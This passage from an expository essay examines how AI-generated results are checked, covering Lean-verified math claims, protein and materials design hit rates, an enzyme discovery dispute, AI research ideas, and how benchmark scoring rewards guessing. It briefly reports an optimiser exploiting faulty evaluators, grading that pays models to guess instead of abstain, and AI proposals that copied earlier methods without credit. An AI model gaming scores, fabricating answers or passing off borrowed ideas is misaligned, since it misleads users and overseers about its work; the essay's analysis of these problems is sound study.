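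Some formal statements are much easier to check than others. One of OpenAI's papers proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The proof runs to 199 pages, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a trick. By contrast, the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by an AI. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

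According to Xena, the strongest evidence for this statement is that Axiom's code proves it. If a definition left out one of the groups, the list would be incomplete, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. The proof does not rule out a definition that is too broad, because including groups that do not belong on the list would make the theorem easier to prove.

Even a correct formal statement can cover less than the paper it accompanies. For about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI did not claim that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the formal proof covers only one of its corollaries. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Lean accepted one counterexample, an *exotic* sphere that has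 the topology of the ordinary four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers also claim that there are infinitely many exotic spheres. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the theorem Lean accepted does not include this further claim.

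People overstate formal results even without AI. In *The Footprint Moved*, the website Artificial Wasteland compares its own pages with the 26 Lean files behind them. It reports that 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved, although six different kernels had accepted every file.

Using several kernels guards against bugs in the proof checker. Lean had a bug in 2026 that could have let a false proof through, and independent kernels are unlikely to share the same one. Listing the axioms a proof uses also helps, because someone could assume the difficult part as an axiom and then prove the rest honestly. Somebody also has to run the code. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and the Xena author's computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He couldn't confirm that it compiled until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor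 cores.

These are all practical obstacles that people can overcome with enough work. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalisation effort but warn that doing it poorly would probably cause lasting damage. A library full of definitions that nobody had read seems like a good example.

### Whether the result is new, and whether it matters

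Lean accepts a centuries-old proof as readily as a new one. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that Anthropic's version of Fermat's Last Theorem follows a 1995 account of the original proof. The work is impressive, but the theorem was not new.

Novelty also comes in degrees. The mathematician Roman Sauer found a technique of his in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The technique replaces a geometric object called a manifold with a construction from another field, ergodic theory. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he still calls the solutions "deeply creative". In Boden's terms this is combinational creativity. A proof assistant such as Lean could not have recognised it, because it checks whether each step is valid, not where the idea came from.

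A correct paper can also fail to acknowledge the work it relies on. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), experts accused OpenAI of research misconduct after the ten results in August, and the company replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness.

A result can also be important without being very original, or original without being very important. Leech and colleagues call the significance of the zeta function paper unprecedented, but they cite an opinion that its method contains "nothing much" original. Nobody has a formal test for either quality. Mathematicians usually judge importance by what a result lets them do next, which may take years to become clear.

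The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He has no doubt that mathematicians could do new things, some of them practical, with the ideas in all 372 cases once they understood them. Understanding them may take a long time. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University, whose senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

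## Proteins, materials and research ideas, where checking is slow or partial

In laboratory science, no program like Lean's kernel can settle whether a new output is good. A test of a protein takes weeks and measures one property, and a research idea may need months of work before anyone knows whether it is useful. Errors in checking therefore matter more than in mathematics, and many outputs stay undecided for years.

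### Proteins designed by "hallucination"

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. There are 20 common amino acids, so a chain of 100 has $20^{100}$, or about $10^{130}$, possible sequences. Most would not fold into a definite shape.

In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination* (2021), Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues searched for sequences that do fold. They used trRosetta, a neural network that had learned from natural proteins to predict how far apart the amino acids in a folded chain will be. The search works as follows:

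1. Start with a random sequence. The predicted map of distances is blurred, because the network finds no definite shape.
2. Change an amino acid at random and predict the map again.
3. Keep the change if the map gets sharper. Occasionally keep one that blurs it, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.

*De novo design of luciferases using deep learning* adapted the "hallucination" method to design light-emitting enzymes, and describes the search as maximising the network's confidence in the predicted structure. The method's name comes from its likeness to DeepDream, a Google program that altered pictures until they strongly activated an image-recognition network, and does not refer to false statements.

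Anishchenko and colleagues had bacteria produce 129 of the designs. Of these, 27 (21%) gave a clean, uniform product whose spectrum fitted the predicted structure. The team worked out the full structures of three, which all closely matched the predictions. A later review, *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes*, counts 62 of the same 129 (48%) as successes, apparently by the looser standard of being soluble and having roughly the right structure.

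Other groups have since used the method to design more complex shapes. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) made rings of identical proteins, with up to 1,550 amino acids. Seven crystal structures differed from the designs by a median of 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, and all seven differed considerably from any previously solved structure.

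These results seem to conflict with findings that a model's own confidence is a poor test of references and facts. The likely explanation is that protein folding follows rules a network can partly learn from examples, while the existence of a particular paper does not. Even so, the network's confidence was misplaced for at least half of the 129 designs, and identifying those designs required laboratory tests.

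### What an 11% hit rate means

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published protein designs by its general-purpose model GPT-6.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes laboratory evidence that some of the designs bind their targets. The main experiment tested *minibinders*, very small proteins meant to stick to a chosen spot on another protein. A partner company, Onava, tested 322 of them against five human proteins, and 35 (10.9%) bound. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that the successes were uneven, with 18 against IL-17A and only one against TrkA.

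GPT-6.2 proposed the three-dimensional shapes. A specialised model called SolubleMPNN then chose the amino acids, and two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, screened out weak candidates before the laboratory made any. The 10.9% is the share of good designs among those that passed this screening. If the screening helped, the share among everything GPT-6.2 proposed was lower.

Hit rates from other projects look very different. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares the result with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives 10% to 15% as typical of current projects. In Anthropic's test, Claude models used publicly available design tools, and the testing company Adaptyv measured the results without knowing which model had designed which protein.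 The research organisation Biohub reports even higher rates for its specialised protein models.

| Designs | Share that bound |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 with specialised tools, 5 targets | 10.9% (35 of 322) |
| RFdiffusion, original paper | 19% |
| Claude models with specialised tools, 15 targets | 26.8% (354 of 1,320) |
| Biohub's models, minibinders only | 36% to 88%, depending on the target |

This table is not a sound basis for ranking the generators, because the projects used different targets and filters. The choice of target alone can change the result greatly. For example, Claude's designs bound the protein TREM2 80% of the time but never bound the protein MBP.

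The distance from known proteins also matters. When OpenAI's researchers gave the model an existing structure and asked only for a new sequence to fit it, 85% of the designs for one target and 62% for another bound. Of the antibody fragments that it partly redesigned, 128 of 182 bound in one experiment and 179 of 272 in another. A new sequence for a structure that already works is a smaller departure than a new shape, and it succeeded about six to eight times as often. (A ranking that favours likely successes will therefore tend to favour small departures.)

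Binding is also only an early test. According to Adaptyv, a candidate medicine must also be stable and possible to manufacture, then have the intended effect in living cells, then in more realistic models of human tissue, and finally be safe and effective in the body. About 95% of Claude's designs passed the stage before binding, which checks whether the laboratory can make the protein at all, so stopping there would have given a yield of 95% instead of 27%. OpenAI's preprint gives no data on binding strength, potency or toxicity, as Faisal points out, so nobody yet knows whether the 35 successes do anything useful once attached.

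The measurement can also fail. Adaptyv dropped a sixteenth target, GDF-8, because the readings were poor, probably due to the target protein sticking to itself. The test therefore didn't show whether the designs for GDF-8 were good.

Computer predictions are a cheaper but weaker check. OpenAI wrote in an earlier article on protein models that such evaluations are often of limited value, because it is unclear whether better scores mean better proteins. The programs that score designs make errors, and a search that optimises the score can exploit them, as AlphaEvolve did with faulty evaluators. *Hallucination of closed repeat proteins containing central pockets* reports that about 74% of some 28,000 designs had scores that predict folding, compared with 0.39% for an older method on a simpler problem. This is a large gain in efficiency, but it still measures what programs predict. GPT-6.2 would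 probably be a bad judge of its own designs. When OpenAI's best internal model had to predict a whole structure from its sequence, it scored 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while ESMFold2 scored 0.93.

The 287 minibinders that failed were departures from known proteins, not fabrications, because OpenAI offered them as candidates for a test. A supplier who sold one as a working binder without testing it would be fabricating.

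### New materials, or old ones misidentified

In materials science, people have disagreed about the check itself. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced GNoME, a system that proposes crystals and predicts whether they are stable, meaning that no mixture of competing compounds has a lower energy. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* that 2.2 million structures were stable compared with previously known materials. About 381,000 remained stable when the new structures were also compared with each other. They confirmed the energies with quantum-mechanical calculations and found that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

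Those 736 are about 0.2% of the 381,000. The other 99.8% were unresolved rather than failed, since hardly anyone had tried to make them.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined GNoME's list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were simple variations on known compounds, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. They also objected to the word "materials". In their view, GNoME had proposed compounds, and a compound becomes a material only when someone shows that it has a function. They were applying the value condition, and did not dispute most of the energy calculations.

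The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make predicted compounds. It chose recipes with the help of models trained on the literature, mixed and heated powders, and identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds (71%) in 17 days.

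Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the A-Lab's products one by one in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. Their main objection concerns disorder. A prediction may place atoms of two metals at alternating positions in a crystal, but in practice the metals often share these positions at random, and the result may be a compound that chemists have known for decades. The two versions have similar X-ray patterns, except that the ordered one should show some extra peaks, which can be weak. Leeman and colleagues thought two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. They also found the automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns unreliable.

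Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but maintained that the laboratory had shown what it set out to show. That is a reasonable defence of the robotics, since the A-Lab did make real substances from recipes it had chosen itself, but it doesn't support the claim of novelty. If Leeman and colleagues are right, none of the products was both new and correctly identified, and the reported 71% came from a checking method that could not distinguish new compounds from known ones. Better robots would not have fixed this problem with interpreting the results.

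### An enzyme system nobody understands

A discovery can also be well established in some respects and unresolved in others. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene beside it, and a series of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing.

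According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), the search covered a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters and ran for 21.5 hours over 949 agent sessions. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and sent 19 reports to people for review. The discovery came from a side investigation, when one agent looked directly at the raw DNA and noticed the repeats "by eye". Before reporting them, the agent counted the repeats and checked whether earlier research already described a similar system.

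Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, give the evidence. It supports different parts of the claim to different degrees:

| Claim | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| The enzyme gene, partner gene and repeats sit together in viral DNA | Anyone can check this in the database |
| The repeats produce distinct RNAs | Supported by laboratory tests and published data on an infected bacterium |
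| The enzyme is active and works on these RNAs | Not shown |
| The system does something for the virus | Unknown |
| Nobody had found it before | Disputed |

The RNAs are abundant, making up as much as 8% of one virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, which suggests that they have a function. At the end of September, Bassi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that the company's experts did not know what the function was, and they still did not know in early October. The resemblance to CRISPR justifies investigating the system but is not evidence that it can edit genes.

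The dispute is about originality. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the system "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), says that its scientists gave only high-level direction. Anthropic also said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

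Outsiders can't easily settle this, since the answer depends on private conversations and on what went into the training data. But the answer hardly affects whether the finding is correct. If the Copenhagen team found the same system independently, that weakens Anthropic's claim to priority but adds evidence that the system is real. If the idea reached Claude from Copenhagen, the agreement adds no evidence, but researchers can still inspect the DNA. In Boden's terms, the result could be true without being new to history, or even to the model.

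### Research ideas before and after somebody tries them

A study proposal is harder to check than a protein because there is nothing to measure until somebody carries out the study, so people usually rate proposals by reading them.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared ideas from researchers in natural language processing with ideas from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They recruited 49 experts to write ideas and 79 to review them. A model rewrote all the ideas in the same style to make their source harder to recognise. On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the human ideas an average of 4.84 for novelty and the AI ideas 5.64, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but not significantly so.

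Some of this came from selection. The system generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and then ranked them. The reviewers agreed with each other only a little more often than chance when separating the best ideas from the worst, so one reviewer's verdict is weak evidence about a particular idea.

The follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether the ratings held after the ideas were carried out. The researchers randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 experts, with 24 ideas from the AI system and 19 from people. Each expert spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI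 ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored slightly higher on many measures.

The fall in novelty ratings is odd, because running an experiment doesn't change whether anyone had the idea before. It suggests that reviewers of the proposals were partly responding to how new the ideas sounded. The study is small and the models are more than two years old, so it would be unwise to conclude that current systems have worse ideas than people. The finding that experts overestimated plausible proposals seems more durable, and it emerged only after about 4,300 hours of work.

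Reviewers can also miss copying. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 AI-written research proposals, whereas Si and colleagues had asked experts to rate how novel proposals seemed. The experts judged that 12 of the 50 (24%) either paraphrased an earlier paper's method step by step or borrowed heavily from it. Gupta and Pruthi confirmed these cases with the earlier papers' authors. Most of the other proposals resembled existing work to some degree, and only a few appeared completely new. None of the copied proposals credited its source, and automatic plagiarism detectors were poor at catching them.

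Experts asked to hunt for a source may see borrowing too readily, which is presumably why Gupta and Pruthi consulted the original authors. Their result still shows how much the verdict depends on what experts are asked. A copied proposal may score very well on plausibility and feasibility, since somebody has already made the method work. But it isn't new, and a reader who doesn't know the earlier paper can't tell that from the text. Searching the literature helps, but can miss an idea expressed in different words.

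### Sorting ideas that nobody can verify

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Noise*, study "unverifiable hallucinations", outputs that go so far beyond established knowledge that checking them against current evidence is impractical. A database search can expose an invented reference, but a newly coined scientific concept has no existing record to check it against, and the model was asked to go beyond existing knowledge.

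Yan and colleagues map such outputs by novelty and verifiability, and distinguish two regions, *creative synthesis* and *groundless fabrication*. To measure how many outputs fall in each, they had language models invent scientific concepts in three technical fields, which gave 32,400 outputs, and collected 1,080 human judgements. Creative synthesis made up 4.7%, or about 1,500 concepts if that is a share of all the outputs. The region persisted when they changed the model, the field, the generation method or the embeddings used to compare concepts.

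This is useful evidence that unverifiable outputs are not all alike, but the method does not justify the names of the regions. Nobody has tested the concepts, so an apparent creative synthesis may be wrong, and a concept that looks groundless may turn out to be right, as Semmelweis's advice about washing hands did. There was also only one human judgement for every 30 outputs, so most of the sorting must rely on automatic measures, with all the weaknesses of embeddings.

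Their other experiment comes closer to a real check because it compares the models' ideas with later science. They tested whether models could arrive at concepts that scientists introduced only after the models' training data ended, and found that the models could approximate some of them. The experiment used controlled settings in which new concepts arise by combining existing ones, so it concerns what Boden calls combinational creativity. It also counts only ideas that scientists went on to publish, so a good idea that nobody has pursued would look like a miss.

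### Labelling and ranking what remains unresolved

An *unresolved output* is a departure from the training data that no available checker can yet accept or reject. Most of GNoME's compounds are unresolved, as is the function of the enzyme system. Calling such an output true would turn a candidate into a fabrication if it later failed, while calling it false would discard it merely for lack of a test. An accurate label would list what people have checked, what they haven't, and which test would resolve the output. For one of OpenAI's 35 successes, the label might be "bound its target in one assay; effect in cells untested".

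People still have to decide what to test first. A simple rule is to rank candidates by the chance that each one works, multiplied by its value if it does and divided by the cost of the test. In the example below, the chances for the two proteins roughly match OpenAI's results, and the other numbers are made up.

| Candidate | Chance of working | Value if it works | Cost of the test | Expected value per unit of cost |
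|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigned antibody fragment | 66% | 1 | 1 | 0.66 |
| New minibinder | 11% | 10 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Proposed function for an unknown enzyme | 2% | 200 | 10 | 0.4 |

The minibinder ranks first, although it will probably fail. A laboratory that ranked candidates only by their chance of success would start with the antibody fragment.

The most useful guide to that chance is probably the record of similar candidates in the same test, since it already includes the errors of the generator and the filter. Predictions by a separate model also help if it has learned the relevant rules, as the structure predictors have to some extent. Passing a cheap early test helps too, because a protein that can't be produced can't bind its target. A precise proposal is better than a vague one because it can fail clearly enough to teach something. Expert ratings of research ideas deserve less weight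 because they fell so far after the experiments. The value column is harder to fill in, and no model or formula in these studies does it reliably.

One objection to ranking ideas by plausibility is that it will favour familiar ones, because the models behind the ranking learned from existing work and are usually most accurate close to it. In OpenAI's figures, small changes to known antibodies succeeded far more often than new minibinders, which makes it tempting to favour familiar designs. A plagiarised proposal might top a list ranked by feasibility. Yoon and colleagues make a related point about searches of DNA databases. Conventional programs sort sequences by features that somebody chose in advance, so they overlook anything unusual in other ways, such as the repeats beside the enzyme gene.

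As the objection says, rankings tend to favor outputs that resemble known examples, but they don't always. Hallucinated proteins often have sequences unrelated to natural ones, yet structure predictors still gave them high confidence scores, and in many cases the predictions were correct. A predictor that has learned how proteins fold can rank a protein highly even if it resembles nothing in the training data. Research ideas have no comparable predictor, so a ranking of them is more likely to favor ideas that resemble what reviewers already know.

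A partial remedy is to set aside some tests for candidates that the ranking rejects, much as the generator of Strauss and colleagues uses a few of its steps to explore. These tests can find good candidates that the ranking would have missed and measure how many there are, but the measurement needs a fair number of tests. If a laboratory used 32 of its 322 tests on randomly chosen rejects and none bound, the true binding rate among the rejects could still be as high as 9% at the 95% confidence level, not much below the 10.9% that OpenAI found among the designs it selected.

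## How evaluations reward or penalise departure

A laboratory that ranks its candidates chooses which departures to test. The rule used to score a language model affects which departures the model makes at all, because developers train models to score well and release the versions that do.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam without penalties for wrong answers, where a student should never leave a blank.

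Suppose two models answer the same 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one responds "I don't know", and the other guesses and is right a tenth of the time. The guessing model scores 64 and the abstaining model 60, although the guessing model also gives 36 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. Letting a model search the web doesn't remove the incentive, because the benchmarks still reward guessing whenever the search finds nothing.

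Their proof shows which behaviour scores highest, but not how many of today's fabrications this incentive causes. *Beyond Binary Rewards* offers some evidence from training, reporting that right-or-wrong rewards often make a model's confidence less accurate and increase its hallucinations in other subjects.

### A stated confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a threshold $t$. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a correct answer earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

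$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$.

For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points, though the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake. The honest model in the example still scores 60, while the guesser now scores $64 - 36 \times 3 = -44$.

| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score at $t = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|
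| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | −1 |
| 10% | 0.1 | −2.6 |

Some school exams and hallucination tests already penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to do the same, and to state in each question how confident a model should be before answering. Stating this threshold lets one model adapt to different penalties. If it is hidden, a cautious model does best under some penalties and a bolder one under others, and developers can argue endlessly about which penalty is fair.

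### A conjecture with a 10% chance of being right

The last row of the table implies that a model maximising its score at $t = 0.75$ would withhold a bold conjecture with a 10% chance of being right, however important it might be.

This happens because the rule gives every correct answer the same score. Suppose instead that a correct answer earns $V$ points and a mistake loses $c$. Answering then raises the expected score if $pV > (1-p)c$. With $p = 0.1$ and $c = 3$, the conjecture is worth stating if $V$ is more than 27. A counterexample to an 87-year-old conjecture is surely worth more than 27 correct answers about birthdays. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't distinguish errors of different sizes. It doesn't distinguish successes that way either.

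Large rewards for correct conjectures can also encourage many wrong ones. If $V = 100$ and $c = 3$, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of success exceeds 2.9%, so a model could still gain by answering when about 97 in every 100 of its conjectures were wrong. That would be tolerable if a computer could check them all overnight, but not if each one took a laboratory a month to check.

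A low threshold may be better where answers are easy to check. At $t = 0.05$, a mistake loses about 0.05 points, and the 10% conjecture gains about 0.05 on average. Users could choose the threshold to set how much speculation they allow, such as 0.05 when they want ideas and 0.99 when they want a medical dose.

The model could also state the conjecture along with its confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a reward for this by averaging over all thresholds. At each threshold $t$, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and abstaining earns $2t - 1$. A model that states a confidence of $p$ counts as answering at every threshold up to $p$ and abstaining above it. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a correct answer earns

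$$\int_0^p 1\,dt + \int_p^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2p - p^2 = 1 - (1-p)^2,$$

and a wrong one earns $-p^2$. This is the same reward as in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. A wrong conjecture stated with 10% confidence now costs only 0.01 points, so the model no longer has a reason to suppress it, but it still gains almost nothing by looking for one.

### Tests of support and tests of rarity

Factuality tests usually count a claim as an error if a reference text or database doesn't support it. Many tests of originality have the opposite fault of rewarding rare wording or unusual techniques without checking whether anything supports the content. These faults matter more when developers optimise for a score than when they only report it, because a model trained only on support learns to withhold discoveries, while training only on rarity teaches it to fabricate in unusual ways. Whiteboard's gates are meant to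 avoid both problems by lowering the imagination score of unsupported answers, but they rely on prompts that define what counts as support, and open research problems come with no such definition.

A published hallucination rate also means little without the details of the test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that, within about two hours of launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed the model's rate in the announcement from 4.2% to 2% and its predecessor's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available models' performance. A rate can also fall because a model answers fewer hard questions, so readers need to know how often the model declined to answer.

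### Raters prefer typical text

After learning from a large collection of text, most chatbots go through *preference training*. People compare answers to the same prompt, a *reward model* learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar text and that this makes models less varied. For a given prompt, they treat the reward for an answer $y$ as

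$$R(y) = q(y) + \alpha \ln b(y) + \text{noise},$$

where $q(y)$ is how good the answer really is and $b(y)$ is the probability that the model gave it before preference training. If $\alpha$ is positive, raters give extra credit to answers that were already likely.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues compared helpfulness ratings within 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The more typical answer tended to get the higher rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and clearer answers may also be more predictable, so part of this preference could be for clarity.

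Preference training normally includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving too far from the original model. With this penalty, the trained model does best if it gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$b(y)^{\gamma} \times e^{q(y)/\beta}, \quad \text{where } \gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta.$$

When several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, and raising the probabilities to the power $\gamma$ favours whichever was already most likely. Suppose that a model knows five equally funny jokes about coffee:

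| Joke | Before preference training | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 56% | 80% |
| B | 30% | 32% | 19% |
| C | 15% | 8% | 0.6% |
| D | 10% | 4% | 0.08% |
| E | 5% | 0.9% | 0.002% |

Joke E is as good as joke A, but at $\gamma = 5$ a user would hear it on average once in about 41,000 requests. To earn the same reward as A, E would have to be better by $\alpha \ln 8$, because A was eight times as likely to begin with. A small bias can therefore remove most of the unusual answers without making any individual answer worse.

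The loss is partly reversible. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking a model for several answers with their probabilities, for example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". In creative writing, the answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those produced by asking directly. The method recovered about two thirds of the variety the model had before preference training, and the researchers found no loss of factual accuracy. This is further evidence that a model's answers can become more varied without containing more fabrication.

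### How similar models' answers are

Researchers disagree about how serious this loss of variety (mode collapse) is. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on prompts that have many good answers and found that their responses varied much less than those of human writers. Larger models often gave less varied responses than smaller ones from the same family.

The benchmark sorts $k$ answers to the same prompt into classes of equivalent answers and counts the classes. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) describes one prompt that tells the model to roll an imaginary 20-sided die. Ten rolls of a real die give about eight different numbers on average, while a model that always answers 17 gives only one. A second score includes quality and is based on a hypothetical user who, after each answer, asks for another with a fixed probability. If that probability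 is 80%, the user sees the third answer 64% of the time, so later answers count for less.

Counting classes of answers doesn't penalise errors, because ten different false answers count as ten classes. The quality score can correct for this only if it is lower for false answers. A score from a model trained on people's preferences may also reintroduce the bias towards typical text.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares answers between models as well as within each one, using open-ended questions from real users. It describes the answers to its best-known example, "Write a metaphor involving time", as falling into just two clusters. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that several kinds of analysis contradict this description. They also object that the original study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to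 unrelated prompts, since any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. They still found some excess similarity and leave open whether the hivemind is real, but they found that different prompts reliably increase variety.

Other work suggests that the extent of the problem depends on the task. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose evenly between options, and more than 94% of calls returned the same one. For some targets, one option was over a million times as likely as the other. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs are too varied on some datasets.

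Raters' taste is not the only cause of repetitive output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data used for its later training. It also cites a finding that, after preference training, the sampled answers to 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a factual test, all meant the same thing. This is good when the answer is right, but when it is wrong, preference training may weaken the detectors that rely on disagreement between samples.

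### Model judges of research proposals

If people's ratings favour the familiar, developers might hope that a capable model would judge original work better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and four experienced researchers scored each one, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who felt strongly confident had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a scale of 1 to 5, and each model had to pick the one that the researcher preferred.

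The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would do so 77% of the time. With 92 pairs, a judge who guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was barely better than chance, and no other model was clearly better than chance. Fable 5 reached 60% only at its highest reasoning effort and scored 48% at low effort.

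Some of the errors arose because the models tended to reward proposals for answering the question that had prompted them, though they had been instructed not to focus on this. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If Baig and colleagues measured this figure in the same way as its overall accuracy, it got only about four of the other 18 right, which is much worse than guessing. Removing the question from the prompt improved the models' results on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

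In a thread about *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed their judgements. One of the benchmark's creators replied that reasoning models can use their thinking time instead, but accepted that a fairer conclusion would compare models with pairs of researchers after a discussion. This qualification matters because researchers agreed only 53% of the time before their discussions, barely better than chance.

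The labels also record which proposals experts liked, and nobody carried the proposals out. Experts' ratings of research ideas changed so much after people tried the ideas that a model could disagree with these labels and be right. But the models' sensitivity to order suggests that many of their disagreements don't come from better judgement.

### Human reviewers and new ideas

Evidence from before chatbots suggests that human review can also penalise novelty. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at a research university, randomly assigned proposals to reviewers and collected 2,130 evaluations. Highly novel proposals got lower scores. So did proposals close to a reviewer's own field, perhaps because experts notice more faults in work they know well.

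Because proposals were assigned at random, the result can't come from reviewers choosing which ones to read. The reviewers may still have been right that highly novel proposals were worse on average. Testing that would require funding the rejected proposals too.

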